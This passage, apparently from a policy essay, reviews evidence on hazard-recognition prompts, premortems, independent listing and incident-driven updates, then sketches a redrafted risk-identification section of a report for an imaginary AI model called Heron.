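These are large gains among people doing their ordinary jobs, and the reference set came from observing the work rather than from a checklist. The crews also spotted more hazards in photographs of other construction scenes, so they had learned more than the dangers of one site.

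It is less clear how much of this came from the energy prompts. *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics* (Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner, 2013) describes the meeting test as a trial of the prompts and the scoring guide together. All three tools included the prompts, and no crew tested an improved meeting or a board without them. The observers included a member of the research team, who presumably knew which crews had the tool.

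The tests also counted all hazards together, so they can't show whether crews became worse at noticing hazards that fit poorly under the ten headings, such as violence from a passer-by or exhaustion after a double shift. Nobody has an equally short list for the harms of a general-purpose AI model. The EU Code's 37 sources of risk may come closest, but nobody has tested them on assessors. The institute also advises against turning the meeting guide into a checklist, because it thinks much of the benefit came from the detail and from judging the meeting as it happened.

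### Imagining that the project has failed

In a *premortem*, the leader tells the team that the project has been a disaster. Each member privately writes down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time. Gary Klein popularized the method in a business article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007).

The best-known statistic about premortems is weaker evidence than it sounds. Collins, in *The premortem*, traces it to an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), who found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened. Klein wrote that imagining this improved people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons, but the experimenters had not assessed whether the reasons were any good. In another study that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. A premortem lowered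 their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence might lead an assessor to keep searching, but it doesn't show that a premortem helps them find another harm.

Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, came much closer to testing unlisted harms. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes for either a premortem or an ordinary brainstorm. The plan came from a real project that had gone wrong in ways its planners had missed, and a panel of senior academics checked which teams had foreseen those problems. The premortem teams foresaw more of them and also named more risks that the panel rated as both original and plausible.

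This reference set is unusually good because it consists of harms that occurred after competent people had failed to list them. But the experiment can have included only 17 to 25 teams, and one project produces few unforeseen harms. Neither group used a form, so the experiment shows only that one open method beat another. It did not test whether a premortem would undo the narrowing caused by a template.

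A premortem may also work by getting people to say what they already know, rather than to imagine new problems. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had said little pointed out that a military planning program would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, in which a premortem reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. It did not affect whether they acted to improve their results. The participants were predicting sports results or setting personal goals, so assessors may behave differently. But the machine learning researchers who often blamed malicious users showed the same tendency, so a developer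 running a premortem could reasonably add a second question, "What did we do that caused this?"

### Separate lists from different people

Bond and colleagues advise group members to make their lists alone, try to double them, and only then meet, because hearing other people's ideas distracts them from their own. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, cite a review of many experiments in which groups that brainstormed together produced fewer distinct ideas than the same number of people working alone. In their own experiment with 43 students, they found no clear difference between group and individual premortems, but they measured confidence in a plan, not the number of ideas.

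The Swiss survey is the best guide to the size of the pool. Its participants produced between 30 and 38 distinct objectives for each decision, and five to nine people were enough to produce all of them. Five to nine seems too few for most risk assessments. Everyone in the survey was considering one region's wastewater, and if the totals include items from the master list, people ticking the same list would soon stop adding anything new. The two warfarin groups had ten people between them and still missed an estimated 80 risks. A model used in hospitals, schools and banks presumably needs a larger pool.

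If asking people to take another point of view adds little, as in the Swiss study, a developer's staff can't replace a nurse or a farmer in an assessment by imagining what one would say. This is an inference from a single task, and Haag and colleagues did not test whether outsiders find harms that a project's own staff miss. The warfarin and privacy cases make it likely that they do, since patients and carers see parts of a service that its designers leave out of their diagrams.

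### Updating the list after incidents

Forms rely most on updates after incidents, the remedy with the least experimental support. This means checking each incident against the form and adding a prompt if nothing on the form would have led an assessor to it. None of the experiments tested whether assessors find more harms after such an update. The Construction Industry Institute gives several reasons to expect only modest gains: past injuries cover only a small part of what could happen, companies often fail to report incidents and near misses, and their reports are often too thin to learn from. For example, nobody thoroughly investigated the earlier petrol vapour explosions before the one at Buncefield.

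Crews found more hazards when they kept looking during the job. *Experimental field testing of a real-time construction hazard identification and transmission technique* (Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner, 2014) also reports the test of the hazard board. Crews named 77% of hazards while planning and caught another 6%, about a quarter of those they had missed, during the work and before anyone was exposed to them. Forms can also be updated before injuries occur. In *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, 287 workers looked for hazards in an exercise, and researchers then sorted the hazards by energy source to find the kinds that workers were worst at recognising. A regulator could strengthen the prompts for those kinds.

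The wording of the new prompt may matter too. After the Claude incidents, an AI developer could add "a misconfigured test network" or "harm caused by our own tests" to its form. The MBA experiment supports the second, broader wording, because examples did worse than headings.

### Are the extra harms worth having?

The evidence on quality mostly contradicts critics' expectation that open searches will produce long lists of trivial or far-fetched harms, which somebody then has to sort. The 295 students rated the objectives they added at 7.23 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.28 for their original ones, and the rating held up even among those with a target of nine. The students were judging their own ideas, though. An outside panel judged the risks in the torpedo experiment, but both groups there searched without a form, so the experiment can't show whether a form would have produced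 fewer trivial risks.

The best record of how long premortems take is EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. EFCOG, an association of contractors for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. Each took about three hours, and the teams identified 1,232 risks in total, an average of 32 per premortem. A team on a typical project needed about five and a half minutes to identify each risk and plan a response to it.

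The open search in the premortems didn't produce a noticeably larger share of minor risks than the structured review that followed. Of the premortem risks that project teams later graded, 40% were low, 41% moderate and 13% high, and the other 6% were events beyond anyone's control. In the structured review, the teams went through each project piece by piece, partly with guide lists, and the extra risks they found had much the same mix of grades.

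The projects' final registers contained 425 risks, 313 from the premortems and 112 from the later reviews. These figures can't support EFCOG's claim that the premortem is far more efficient than other methods, because the premortems came first and found the easy risks. They show that a structured review still adds a lot to a free search by professionals. If the 425 risks came from the 19 projects whose risks EFCOG graded, and each premortem produced the project average of 34 risks, then only about half of the premortem risks reached a register. Teams had presumably merged, resolved or dropped the rest.

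Savannah River also sorted risks quickly by having each person put sticky notes on the three that worried them most. This takes almost no effort, but a harm that only one person understands will get at most one vote. The votes are therefore useful for deciding which risks to discuss first, but a poor reason to delete any.

### A redrafted model report

The risk identification part of a frontier model report might name the four risks that the EU Code requires, describe how the company chose its tests, and say that it found no other systemic risks. A reader can't tell from this whether anybody looked for other risks. The version below is for an imaginary model called Heron, and nobody has tested the layout as a whole.

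1. *Free list, 11 January 2027.* Before seeing any risk categories, ten employees each spent 20 minutes alone, writing down how Heron had caused a disaster by 2029 and what the company had done to bring it about. They then learned that first lists usually miss about half of what matters, and each tried to add six more. Together they named 61 different harms.
2. *Outside list, 13 January.* Eight people who had not seen the staff's list did the same exercise after a demonstration of Heron. They included a nurse, a farm adviser, a fraud investigator and two people whose jobs the model may change. They named 40 harms, of which 16 were also on the staff's list.
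3. *Required categories, 18 January.* The assessors compared all 85 harms with the Code's four named risks, and 31 fitted. They marked separately any harm that they thought of only after reading the categories.
4. *Other risks.* Nine more harms go forward for analysis, including a fault that stops thousands of clinics' appointment systems on the same morning. If this field were empty, the company would have to state who had searched, for how long and with what prompts.
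5. *Rejected harms.* The other 45 are in a log, with reasons. Three entries follow.

| Harm | Raised by | Reason for rejection | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A region plants one variety of wheat on Heron's advice and a fungus destroys it | Outside list | Older models could give the same advice | A third of farms in any region use apps built on Heron |
| A tutoring app teaches a mistaken method to a whole year of pupils | Both lists | Teachers would notice within weeks | An education ministry adopts the app |
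| People become worse at chess | Free list | Trivial | – |

The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many harms both groups missed. Using the calculation that researchers applied to the warfarin service, the total would be about 61 × 40 / 16, or 153 harms, of which the two groups found 85. The true total is probably higher, because both groups will have named the obvious harms. At Savannah River's pace, a team would need just under eight hours to work through 85 harms.

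Putting the free list first has only the indirect support described above, but it takes each of the ten employees only about half an hour. The date lets an outsider separate what people thought of unaided from what they added after seeing the form. Hardly any existing studies allow this. A company could also test for narrowing by showing the categories first to a random half of its staff.

Required categories have the strongest support, but only for the harms they list, because both the Swiss participants and the MBA students recognised many items on a list that they had failed to think of themselves. The evidence for the "other risks" rule comes from the students, who mostly ignored a plain request for more items but responded to a request that explained why. They were listing their own goals, and nobody was going to hold them to their answers. A company that must fill in the field every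 time may learn to enter harmless items or copy last year's account of its search.

Outsiders can probably supply knowledge that the staff lack, though no experiment shows how many more harms they would identify for an AI model. They would need some access to the model before release, which companies may resist.

The log has no experimental support. The argument for it comes from two cases. The warfarin group "parked" the general problem and never returned to it, and the EU Code does not expressly require a company to name the candidate risks it rejects. Keeping a log could also backfire. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) ran premortems in government quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record, partly because leaked results might undermine support for the plan. Staff who expect their worries to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit may stop writing them down, and the log would then cause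 the omissions it was meant to expose. A company could publish only the number of rejected harms and the reasons by type, and let the regulator read the full entries. That would protect staff from the press, but it might not make them more candid if they fear the regulator.
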